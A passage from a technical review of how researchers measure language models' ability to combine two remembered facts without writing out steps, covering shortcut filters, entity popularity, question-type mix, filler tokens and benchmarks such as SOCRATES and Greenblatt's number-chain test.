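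Nobody seems to have used this as the standard filter for two-hop questions, but it would be easy to do. Kofi Annan was born in 1938, when Enrico Fermi won the physics prize. If a model answers "Albert Einstein" for John Glenn and "Enrico Fermi" for Kofi Annan, its answer evidently depends on the person. If it answers "Albert Einstein" for both, and for several others, the answer for Glenn was probably a guess. One replacement wouldn't be enough, since the model may have composed the facts for Glenn, failed to do so for Annan, and named the most famous laureate instead.

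Replacing the head entity can't rule out the direct links that the corpus search is meant to find, because a model that has learned a link from each person to an answer would also change its answer when the person changes. Testers would also have to check that the correct answer changes, which it often doesn't when the answers are countries.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues also found that as they gave GPT-3 more worked examples, its accuracy improved but its predictions depended less on the part of the input that they replaced. Their tasks were natural language inference and paraphrase detection, so this may not carry over to two-hop questions. But many two-hop tests put worked examples in the prompt, and it would be worth checking whether the examples also teach the model which answers are common.

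Another option is to look inside the model for the bridge entity. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned properly but not when they took a shortcut. Looking for that representation could help identify real successes among the answers that an ablated question has flagged, but it can't yet settle individual cases. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 46–75% of correct answers that had passed both of their ablated tests, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the model may have taken a shortcut that the tests missed, or the method may have failed to find a bridge entity that was there.

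### Removing evidence instead of words

When the facts come from documents in the prompt, testers can delete a document instead of changing the question. Shortcuts are also common in this setting. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, read 50 HotpotQA questions that were supposed to require a bridge entity and found that 26 could be answered by matching words. One asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be by a football statistics body in 1992. Only one of the supplied documents mentions such a vote, so a reader can find the answer without learning who the father is.

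Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measure how much this matters for recent models. They take the questions that a model answers correctly with all the documents, remove the evidence for one hop at a time, and count how often the model then fails. They call the result the Behavioral Necessity Rate. If $R$ is the set of questions answered correctly with all the documents, $H_i$ the hops of question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 when the model still answers correctly without the evidence for hop $h$ and 0 otherwise, then

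$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i}(1 - D_{ih}).$$

A rate of 100% would mean that the model needed every piece of evidence. On three standard datasets, the average for three 2026 models was between 16.6% and 27.4%, so the models usually still got the answer after losing the evidence for a hop. Tao and colleagues also deleted irrelevant text of similar length. This hardly affected accuracy, so the failures weren't just a reaction to missing text.

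They then rebuilt 790 questions from one of these datasets, MuSiQue, replacing the real names with invented ones and adding complete false trails. In one example, a man's son wrote a manuscript held in one museum, and his nephew wrote another held in a different museum. A model that only looks for a manuscript and a museum can't distinguish the two. The rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly.

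The low rates on the original datasets don't mean that the models were guessing. A model may know the deleted fact from its training and combine it with the remaining document, which would be valid two-hop reasoning. Questions about remembered facts have no equivalent test, because testers can't delete a fact from a model's memory as cleanly as they can delete a document. They have to remove words from the question instead, and a right answer then has to come from a guess or from the model filling in the missing words. The false trails would also be useful for questions about remembered facts, which are more convincing if a model that guesses could give a plausible wrong answer.

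### The combined effect of the SOCRATES filters

Average latent composability was about three times as high on Yang and colleagues' unfiltered set as on SOCRATES, although the two sets have nearly the same mix of relations. If models compose facts equally often on both sets, roughly two-thirds of the successes on the unfiltered set came from shortcuts.

The two-thirds figure depends on that assumption. The corpus search tends to remove well-documented entities, so the remaining facts may be harder to combine, in which case shortcuts account for less. The filters also discard some answers that a model reached by composition. Both effects make the fall larger than shortcuts alone would. However, shortcuts that no filter catches still inflate the score on SOCRATES.

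The two sets also differ in the corpus search, the name filter, the rules on accidental matches and the removal of guesses from the score. Changing one filter at a time wouldn't fully separate their effects, because the filters overlap. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 180 answers right on an unfiltered set, and only 60 remain after filtering with both the corpus search and the ablated questions.

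| Why the answer is removed | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the corpus search catches it | 40 |
| Only the ablated questions catch it | 30 |
| Both catch it | 50 |
| Neither catches it | 60 |

If the tester applies the corpus search first, the search removes 90 answers and the ablated questions remove another 30. In the reverse order, the ablated questions remove 80 and the corpus search removes 40. The corpus search therefore accounts for three-quarters or one-third of the removed answers, depending only on the order.

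To separate the effects, a tester would score the same model with every combination of the four filters on and off, for 16 scores in total. The ablated questions are the easiest to start with because they need no change to the dataset. Scoring the unfiltered set with guesses removed, and SOCRATES with guesses left in, would already show how much of the threefold difference comes from guesses a model can make without seeing the head entity.

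## Entity popularity and the mix of question types

Filtering out shortcuts also changes which entities a dataset asks about, because the SOCRATES corpus search tends to remove well-documented entities. A model can therefore score differently on two datasets only because one asks about better-known people and places. The type of question matters at least as much. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o composed known facts 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% of the time when it was a year, so its average depends mostly on how many questions of each type the dataset contains.

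### What popularity changes

Models answer single-fact questions more accurately when the entities are popular. PopQA, a 2023 dataset by Alex Mallen and colleagues, covers about 11,000 entities, from famous to little known, and measures their popularity by Wikipedia page views. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia and recorded where each entity appeared in the text. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in training. OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on far more text, correctly answered 13.9% and 74%. The overall scores are low because most PopQA questions are about rare facts.

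*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship in another OLMo model across many languages. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this was already true early in training.

Popularity also affects how easily a false statement in the prompt can override a fact the model has learned. Gottesman and colleagues took questions that their model had answered correctly at some point in training and put a false answer in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. A single-hop check counts all these facts as known, but those that are easily overridden may also be harder to use in a two-hop question.

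Third, popularity affects shortcuts because popular entities appear in more documents, which gives the head and answer entities more chances to appear together. A model that does well on famous entities may be good at composition, know those facts more reliably, or use more shortcuts.

*ShadowBench* (2026) tested models on questions that hide the names of entities. The strongest models did better on popular entities in every category, and this advantage grew with model size. Models with 8 billion parameters gave less regular results in areas such as sports. The advantage on popular entities could mean that popularity helps a model identify an unnamed entity, but it would also appear if the models knew less about obscure ones.

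### Ways to measure popularity

Page views are a common measure. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) checked whether they match models' familiarity with entity names. For an entity $e$ whose name has $L$ tokens, the paper averages the log-probability that a model gives to each token:

$$\text{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell}).$$

A higher score means that the name is less surprising to the model. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this score and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the entities identically. This correlation is fairly strong, but a name can also be unsurprising because it consists of common words, and a model that recognises a name may have learned few facts about the entity.

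Page views can also come from the wrong period. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts them only through December 2024, when the training data of the OLMo model it studies ends. Some entities become much more popular after that date (the paper's example is Greenland), and the model can't have learned from text written later.

Another way to measure an entity's popularity is to count its statements in Wikidata. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides entities into those with fewer than 20 statements (62%), 20 to 49 (33%) and at least 50 (5%). The effect of popularity depended on the model, so a correction that suits one model may not suit another. Llama 4 Scout, for example, recalled only 6–8% of the reference facts in each group.

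These measures often give different results. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures popularity by how many facts in a knowledge graph point to an entity. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 such facts but appeared only once in the paper's sample of Wikipedia text. Page views and frequency in that sample had a rank correlation of just 0.351.

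Counts from the training text come closest to measuring what a model was trained on, and counts of how often two entities appear together seem to predict accuracy best. Gottesman and colleagues compared five measures on PopQA: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, mentions of each, and the number of passages that mention both. The last correlated most strongly with their model's accuracy. This makes sense, because a model can't learn whom John Lennon married from a passage that never mentions Yoko Ono.

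Counting pairs accurately is difficult, though. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a text may call the city "his hometown". When Gottesman and colleagues searched for every listed name of an entity, ignoring capital letters, the share of correct matches fell as low as 27% as they looked at more results per entity. With their own index, which links each mention to a particular entity, the share stayed above 97%. The SOCRATES corpus search uses the less precise name matching. False matches there only remove usable questions, but they would badly distort popularity counts.

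A two-hop question has three entities, and the popularity of each affects a different part of the test.

| Entity or pair | What its popularity mainly affects | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Head entity | Whether the model knows the first fact | Page views or mentions before the end of the training data |
| Head and bridge together | How firmly the model holds the first fact | Passages that mention both |
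| Bridge entity | How many facts the model knows about it, and perhaps how easily the model finds it when the question doesn't name it | Mentions, or Wikidata statements |
| Bridge and answer together | How firmly the model holds the second fact | Passages that mention both |
| Answer entity | How often a guess is right | Share of questions with that answer |
| Head and answer together | Whether a direct link could replace composition | Passages that mention both |

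Testers who measure the popularity of only one entity can miss large differences between questions. Suppose two questions ask for the spouse of a song's performer, one about "Imagine" and the other about a forgotten Lennon album track. Both have the same bridge entity, Lennon, and the same answer, so a control for the bridge entity's popularity would treat them as equal, even though a model is much more likely to know who performed "Imagine".

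### How the datasets choose their entities

For TwoHopFact, Yang and colleagues selected entities with as many reference links as possible. Some are still fairly obscure. For example, one prompt asks who founded the developer of the video game *Armour-Geddon*. Yang and colleagues also limited how often a bridge entity could recur, and none accounts for more than 15% of the prompts in any composition type.

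The largest composition types were also reduced, but the sizes still vary widely. The largest type, on the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters, has 3,761 prompts, while the smallest, on the spouses of chief executives, has 31. In about half of all prompts, the bridge entity is a novel's author or a video game's developer. An average over the dataset therefore depends heavily on how much models have learned about novelists and game studios.

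Biran and colleagues selected only the bridge entities for popularity, choosing those with the most Wikidata statements. The head entity can still be obscure, because a famous country is the birthplace of many little-known people. They also limited the number of cases for each type of bridge entity, which stops any one type from dominating the sample. Without such a limit, a few relations can supply most of the questions. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, 18,740 of the 18,893 chains with a country as the bridge entity reach it through two relations, country of citizenship and country of origin.

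SOCRATES sets a minimum level of popularity instead of selecting the most popular entities. The two entities in each single fact must appear together in at least one Dolma document. Yang and colleagues also found that when every open model they tested failed a single hop, the cause was either an error in the answer list or an unpopular fact, so they dropped those cases. Both rules are fairly weak. One shared document is very little evidence that a model could have learned a fact, and a fact stays in the dataset if even one open model knows it. The second rule also removes facts that only the commercial models know, which are likely the most obscure in the dataset.

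None of these choices makes the questions equally hard. In the test that includes the question about Tesla's age and atomic numbers, restricting the questions to better-known facts improved Claude Opus 4's score but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. The test's author chose those facts by judgement, without a measure such as page views, and the restriction also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the scores don't isolate the effect of popularity.

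### When the better model gets the lower score

Entity popularity can distort a comparison between models even when the single-hop check is perfect. In the invented example below, a small model and a large model answer the same two-hop questions. For each model, the table counts only the two-hop questions for which that model answers both single-hop questions correctly.

| Known questions | Small model | Large model |
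|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 60 of 100 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Obscure entities | 2 of 20 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All | 62 of 120 (52%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

The large model does better on both popular and obscure entities, but its overall rate is less than half the small model's because 80% of its known questions are about obscure entities, compared with 17% of the small model's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

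The bias can also favour larger models. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters and found that extra size helped mainly with facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, and made little difference to rarer facts. If a larger model's additional facts are mostly common ones, its pooled rate could rise without any improvement in composition.

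### Stratifying, matching and regression

The simplest remedy is to stratify by popularity, reporting a separate rate for each level. If testers need a single figure, they can apply the same weights to every model. With popular and obscure questions weighted equally, the small model scores 35% and the large one 40%. With the large model's mix of 20% popular and 80% obscure questions, the small model scores 20% and the large one 25%. The large model scores higher with any fixed weights because it scores higher in both groups.

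But the small model can recall the facts for only 20 obscure questions, and 2 right out of 20 gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%. The large model's 15% falls well inside that range. The 20 questions are probably also the easiest of the obscure ones, since even the small model can recall their facts. Using more popularity levels would reduce this problem but leave fewer questions at each level.

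Matching compares questions that are as similar as possible. To compare the two models, a tester could pair each of the small model's 120 known questions with one that the large model knows, with the same relations and similar counts in the training text. This uses at most 120 of the large model's 500 questions. Scoring both models on their shared questions is stricter, because it also keeps everything else about the question the same. Matching on popularity is more useful for comparing question types, because no question can belong to both. A tester could pair country questions with year questions whose single facts are about equally common.

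Regression can use all the questions. If $P$ is the probability that model $m$ composes the facts in a question of type $t$, a tester might fit

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_m + \beta_1\log(1+n_{12}) + \beta_2\log(1+n_{23}) + \gamma_t,$$

where $n_{12}$ is the number of passages that mention both the head and bridge entities, and $n_{23}$ is the number that mention both the bridge and answer entities. The difference between two models' values of $\alpha_m$ then estimates how much better one composes facts at the same popularity and for the same type of question.

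A simpler version, which only separates popular from obscure entities, is enough for the invented example. With this version, the large model's estimated odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) are about 1.3 times the small model's, compared with 0.3 times without the control for popularity. The 95% interval around 1.3 is about 0.75 to 2.2, so the data no longer suggest that the large model is worse, but they don't establish that it is better.

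The formula also assumes that popularity helps every model equally, which the results in *Beyond Questions* make doubtful. Testers can let the effect differ between models, but then the difference between two models changes with popularity and can't be given as a single number.

A tester could control for how confidently each model answers the single hops instead of controlling for popularity. That would directly measure how strongly the model has learned each fact. But if a large model composes more facts because it has learned them more strongly, this control would remove that advantage, while a control for popularity would keep it. The right choice depends on whether the tester wants to know how well a model combines facts it has learned equally strongly or facts that are equally common.

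### Country questions and year questions

In the final SOCRATES dataset, 96% of questions have a year as the bridge entity. Text about a university often mentions other facts about its country, so the corpus search removed most questions with a country as the bridge. Text about an actor rarely mentions who won the chemistry prize in the year the actor was born, so most year questions remained. The share of year questions was even higher before Yang and colleagues removed some of them to reduce the imbalance.

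| Bridge entity | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| University | 58 | too few to report | too few to report |
| City | 33 | too few to report | too few to report |
| All | 7,232 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The percentages measure latent composability. The difference between countries and years is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's overall score implies that about 140 country questions counted towards its result, which would give its country score a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 90%. These few questions account for about a quarter of its 438 successes.

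If a share $w$ of the questions had a country as the bridge entity and the rest had a year, GPT-4o's score would be

$$84.5\%\times w + 5.7\%\times(1-w).$$

| Share of country questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| 90% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

With an equal mix of question types, GPT-4o would score about 45%, six times its published average, without answering any question differently. The two models also switch places once country questions make up more than about a third of the mix. GPT-4o's lead on country questions is only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, but the overall ranking still depends on a proportion that the corpus search happened to produce.

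No mix of question types is obviously correct. Yang and colleagues recommend using diverse bridge types and analysing them separately, which seems right. If testers also want an average, they should choose the weights before they see the results.

Balesni and colleagues also found large differences between question types. On real-world facts, many models scored zero in most categories without a chain of thought. When questions joined an invented fact to a real one, accuracy varied substantially with the types of both the bridge entity and the answer entity. An average across such categories may not be close to the accuracy in any of them.

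TwoHopFact contains no year questions, and only about 1% of its prompts have a country as the bridge entity. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues tested whether describing the bridge entity strengthened the model's internal representation of it, and whether strengthening that representation made the two-hop prediction more like the single-hop one. When the prompt asked for the anthem of the country with a given capital, both happened in 66–82% of cases at the best layer, across three sizes of LLaMA-2. Chance would give 25%, and the smallest model reached at most 46% over the whole dataset. The test doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly, and the anthem type is one of the best of 52 types, so its high figures are probably partly due to luck. But the result suggests that models' success with countries isn't limited to SOCRATES.

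### Possible causes of the difference

Countries may do better because they are popular, with long Wikipedia articles and many Wikidata statements. But years could easily rank as more popular in a count of the training text, since "1984", for example, appears in a great many documents. The popularity of the head entities can't be the main explanation, because most of the country questions start from a university, and many of these universities are obscure outside their own country. The Royal University of Law and Economics in Cambodia is a typical example.

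Another proposed cause is the number of possible values. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that composition is harder for what they call high-arity relations, and they include relations that lead to years in this group. The proof covers only single-layer transformers. A simple count of possible bridge entities is also evidence against this explanation, since there are about 200 countries but only about 120 years since the first Nobel Prizes in 1901, and fewer still for events such as the Eurovision Song Contest. Models can still succeed when the bridge entity is a number. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the test with the Tesla question, where most bridge entities are numbers such as ages. However, Gemini 3 Pro is much newer than GPT-4o, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

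Years may also be easier to confuse with each other. A model that only roughly recalls when John Glenn was born might pick 1922 instead of 1921 and name Niels Bohr instead of Albert Einstein. Testers could check for this by counting wrong answers that would be right for a neighbouring year. One failure that Yang and colleagues report doesn't fit this pattern. Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946, when Hermann Hesse won the literature prize, but Qwen 2 72B named Albert Camus, who won in 1957.

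Yang and colleagues suggest that models more often see facts about countries in combination during training, which is a separate cause from popularity. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments on invented people, extra two-hop statements about a person helped only if some of them left out the bridge entity, so more text about the person was not enough. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear together in long natural documents would have a similar effect.

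Yang and colleagues tried to read the bridge entity from the internal state of Mistral 7B at the end of the first hop, using only questions for which the model knew both facts. They succeeded more often for countries than for years, which suggests that the model often fails at the first hop, when it has to identify the year. But the method may be biased against years, because it inserts the internal state into a prompt that describes named things such as Samsung and Leonardo DiCaprio, and a model may be less likely to continue such a list with a number.

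SOCRATES can't separate these causes because the type of bridge entity largely determines the rest of the question. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, 36 for a numeric country code and 7 for the year the country was founded. Of the 6,975 year questions, 5,118 ask who won a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament, and the rest ask about the host of an event. Models could therefore score high on country questions because anthems are easy to recall, and low on year questions because prizewinners are hard to recall, even if they identify countries and years equally well. A regression can't correct for this because no second relation appears with both types of bridge entity.

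Comparing only questions that start from a university would remove some of the differences between country and year questions. SOCRATES has 138 such country questions and 716 such year questions, which testers could match on how often each university appears with its country or founding year. They could also compare years with each other. GPT-4o composed facts on roughly 300 year questions, which is probably enough to test whether it does better with years that appear more often in training text, or with years whose facts appear in combination more often.

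Researchers would need to write new questions to separate the effect of the bridge entity's type from that of the second relation. Two questions could start from the same university, one going through its country and the other through its founding year, and both could ask for a person, such as the country's first president or that year's literature laureate. If models still did much better on the country questions when all the single facts were about equally common, neither the head entity nor the kind of answer could explain the gap. The remaining explanations would be something about countries and years themselves, or how often the training text combines their facts.

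## Preventing written reasoning and comparing with it

The SOCRATES scores for year and country questions measure latent reasoning only if the models didn't write down the year or country first. Testers therefore need a way to stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and a rule for handling answers where it does so anyway. Many also rerun the questions with written reasoning allowed, which helps show whether the model had the facts it needed.

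### What counts as an immediate answer

A model answers without written reasoning if nothing it writes before the answer helps it get there. "The answer is Yoko Ono" meets this condition, and so does "Yoko Ono, the wife of John Lennon", because the bridge entity, Lennon, comes after the answer. "John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono" doesn't, because the model can read Lennon's name in its own text by the time it names Ono.

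For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues tell the model to fill in a blank and write only what belongs there. They discard an answer if it names the bridge entity before the answer entity. They also discard answers that list several candidates, since a model that writes "Albert Einstein or Niels Bohr" hasn't chosen between them. A search for the bridge entity's name can still miss a written step that describes the entity without naming it, as in "the former Beatle's wife, Yoko Ono".

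The score can change a lot depending on how answers that state the bridge entity first are treated. Suppose a model knows both facts for 600 questions. It writes the bridge entity first on 100 of them and gets 95 right. It answers the other 500 immediately and gets 50 right.

| Treatment of the 100 answers with a written step | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them like any others | 145/600 (24%) |
| Leave them out | 50/500 (10%) |
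| Count them as wrong | 50/600 (8%) |

Leaving out the 100 questions where the model wrote out a step works well if it does so at random. If it does so mainly on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier than the full set, and 10% overestimates the model's accuracy without written steps. Counting the 100 as wrong gives a minimum for that accuracy, because the model might have answered some of them correctly without the written step.

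Testers can also word the prompt so that the model must answer without first writing an intermediate step. In *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt ends with a person's name and "was born in the year of", so the model has to continue with a year. Every model scored at least 99.1% on single-hop questions with the same ending, so the format can't explain why most of them scored close to chance on two-hop questions.

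In their experiments on invented facts, Balesni and colleagues go further and restrict open models to tokens that belong to one of the possible answers. This rules out written reasoning entirely. It also makes guessing easier, because the model can't give an answer that isn't on the list, so the score needs to be compared with the score from random guessing.

### Models that reason by default

Telling a model to answer directly is usually enough to prevent written reasoning if the model doesn't reason by default. Reasoning models are harder to test because their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering, and they may do so even when told not to. Balesni and colleagues leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series for this reason, so their tests omit many of the strongest models.

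With an open model, testers control all the text the model sees, including the start of its own reply. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) start each reply from the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 with an empty reasoning section, so the model continues from the point where its reasoning would normally have ended.

Commercial models allow less control. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with any reasoning as wrong. The prompts also contained 20 worked examples, which made Gemini much less likely to reason.

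Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%, for two main reasons. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit didn't change the scores substantially. Gemini also did no better than chance, or barely better, on four-hop questions, which a model that wrote out every step should often get right.

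Both reasons are better evidence against long hidden reasoning than against short. "Tesla died at 86" fits easily into 20 tokens, and a two-hop question needs no more reasoning than that. However, the unusual format may have hurt Gemini's performance, and counting replies with reasoning as wrong also lowers its score. The true figure could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than the published one.

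### Written reasoning as a control

If a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers immediately but right when it writes out the steps, it must have had access to both facts. It also understood the question and could give an answer that matched the reference. The comparison therefore rules out most explanations other than a composition failure, which makes it much stronger evidence of one than the wrong answer alone.

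On SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined known facts 92.8% of the time with written reasoning and 7.6% of the time without it. Missing facts and badly worded questions can explain only a small part of its failures without written reasoning, since either would also have lowered the 92.8% figure.

In 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with written reasoning, the model wrote down the wrong bridge entity. It had passed the single-hop check on these questions, so it had named the right bridge entity when asked for it directly. Most likely, it had learned some first facts only weakly and recalled them under one wording but not another. When it wrote the right bridge entity, it nearly always answered the full question correctly.

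A model could be able to work through the steps silently but fail to do so because nobody asked it to. Yang and colleagues tested this with an instruction to think through the steps internally. The result was 6.1%, lower than GPT-4o's 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.4% under the ordinary instruction.

However, success with written reasoning doesn't prove that the model could have recalled both facts immediately. A model that writes freely can describe a person's career, try several birth years and reject the ones that don't fit. A fact that takes three sentences to recall isn't available to a model that has to answer at once. The single-hop check tests whether the model can recall each fact immediately, but only if it has to answer the single-hop questions without written reasoning too.

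Balesni and colleagues test 19 models on the questions from *Hopping Too Late*, with and without written reasoning. To prevent written reasoning, they tell the model to answer both the single-hop and two-hop questions with a single noun phrase, without any reasoning, and to make a best guess if the answer is ambiguous. For the comparison, they tell the model to answer step by step. GPT-4o then judges whether each reply contains the reference answer.

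This marking rule is looser than the one for SOCRATES. A reply could pass even if it lists two candidates or names the bridge entity first. In their experiments on invented facts, Balesni and colleagues also check that a correct reply doesn't contain the bridge entity, but they describe no such check for the real-world questions. Any undetected written steps would have raised the scores for immediate answers, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

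The gap appeared across the leading models of the time. With written reasoning, most models apart from Qwen 2.5 had at least some success in half or more of the question categories. This is a fairly low bar, because the test counts only questions whose single facts the model knows. If a model fails on a whole category even when it can write out the steps, the cause is probably a badly worded question, a faulty reference answer or a very small category. Its failure on those questions without written reasoning is then weak evidence about latent reasoning.

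These results are now old. Yang and colleagues published theirs in November 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models available. Balesni and colleagues list model versions from January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to April 2025 (GPT-4.1). Their text also mentions the Claude 4 family, but none of the 18 models they list belongs to it.

### Chains built from whole numbers

Greenblatt's test, published in January 2026, includes newer models and uses a different kind of question. Each chain starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The number then picks out something else:

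- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that number to join the Union
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number.

A chain can continue from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from most prizewinners to their year or day of the month of birth. One three-hop question goes from Alexander Pushkin's age at death to the state with that number in the order of joining the Union, and then to that state's flower.

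Numbers are useful bridges because they connect subjects that people rarely write about together. A text about Tesla is unlikely to mention the element whose atomic number equals his age at death. Greenblatt relies on this instead of searching training text. Excluding phrases such as "17th US president" and setting a 5% limit on common answers also help prevent guessing. No chain uses the same kind of link twice, which rules out questions such as "What element has atomic number (the atomic number of oxygen)?" Claude 3.5 Haiku is presumably a decent guesser but scored very low on the two-hop questions, so the protection against guessing seems to work.

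| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler is the numbers from 1 to 300, written after the question. GPT-4 got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Newer models weren't always better. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.

As a control, Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 reason in writing, and it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, with more than 95% correct at every chain length. The questions are therefore clear, and a strong model can recall the facts. A small reservation is that Opus 4.5 also wrote some of the trivia questions that start the chains, so part of its high score may come from agreement with its own output.

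No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. With filler, Gemini's score on three hops was 57% of its score on two. If its score had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four, it would have been about 19%. The sharper drop that actually occurred fits the idea that a model runs out of layers, though four-hop questions may also contain harder facts.

A related experiment separates recalling two facts from using one to find the other. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. A model can recall these numbers in parallel because neither depends on the other. The harder version asks for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, so the model has to finish the addition before it can recall the element.

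| Model | Sum of two facts | Element whose atomic number is the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with the question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Opus 4.5 answered nearly every single-hop question correctly in the main test, so it must almost always be able to name an element from its atomic number. The large drop must therefore come mostly from having to do that lookup after the others. The two versions use slightly different facts, because the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting points, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points or more.

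### Filler text and repeated questions

Filler helps even though it contains no information about the question. A model computes an internal state for every token in the prompt, and later tokens can draw on the states of earlier ones. Putting 300 numbers between the question and the answer therefore gives the model hundreds of extra positions at which to look up facts before it answers. The model can do more work in parallel, but it still can't carry out a longer sequence of steps than its layers allow, because filler doesn't add layers.

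Repeating the question several times works about as well. One plausible reason is that a model reads from left to right. In "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", it reads "element" before it reaches "Tesla". By the second copy, the model can use the whole question at every word.

Neither method breaks the rule against written reasoning, because the tester supplies the extra text and it contains no intermediate step. But the choice affects the score so much that a score means little without its setting. For comparisons across many models, Greenblatt shows the best result out of three settings (filler, five repeats, or neither). This reduces the risk of underestimating a model's ability, but also slightly favours lucky results.

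Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in open models. On one set of two-hop questions, which ask for a letter in a name (such as the final letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state), filler improved DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. On a simpler addition task, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as each other, while scrambled versions helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to process the question.

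Filler doesn't always help. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Brauer and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who found no benefit when they replaced a chain of thought with dots. In *Physics of Language Models*, 500 tokens of irrelevant background text mostly erased the advantage over guessing that the largest models had on two-hop questions. Those models have 8 billion parameters, so the ability to use filler may appear only in much larger ones.

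To check that the models used the filler, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question into the other. With 100 dots, DeepSeek V3 then answered the question the states came from 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both prompts, so the change must have come from what the model had computed at those positions.

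They also used the logit lens to examine the filler positions when the model added two facts. When the model answered correctly, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts still appeared but the sum didn't. The model had evidently recalled the facts but failed to combine them. A single-hop check is meant to distinguish this kind of failure from missing knowledge using only the model's answers. However, these results are averages over many questions, and adding two numbers differs from using a bridge entity to find a second fact.

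### Greenblatt's scores and SOCRATES

Gemini 3 Pro's 60% and GPT-4o's 7.6% measure different things, so they are not evidence that models became eight times better at latent reasoning in a little over a year.

| | SOCRATES | Greenblatt's test |
|---|---|---|
| What the score is a share of | Questions whose two facts the model knows, after removing right answers it could have guessed | All questions |
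| Protection against shortcuts | Corpus search, name filter and ablated questions | Choice of question templates |
| Typical bridge entity | A year (96% of questions) | A whole number |
| Help in the prompt | An instruction to fill in the blank | Worked examples, plus filler or repeats in the best results |

Greenblatt's scores aren't conditioned on which facts each model can recall, because only Opus 4.5 took the single-hop test. Conditioning would probably raise the scores. If Gemini could recall both facts for nearly all the questions it got right, its accuracy on questions where it could recall both would be at least about 60%.

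Other differences have the opposite effect or an unknown one. Worked examples and filler raise Greenblatt's figures. Many of the questions about prizewinners also require the model to add 1900 to a number, an extra step that SOCRATES doesn't have. A corpus search removes pairs of entities that appear together by accident, while well-chosen templates only make such pairs unlikely.

Some of the improvement is certainly real, because the older GPT-4 did far worse than Gemini on the same questions. Measuring the improvement since GPT-4o would require running GPT-4o and Gemini on one dataset with the same prompt and the same single-hop check. Both tests include questions whose second hop is the winner of a Nobel Prize in a given year, and these would be a natural place to start.

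### Models from later in 2026

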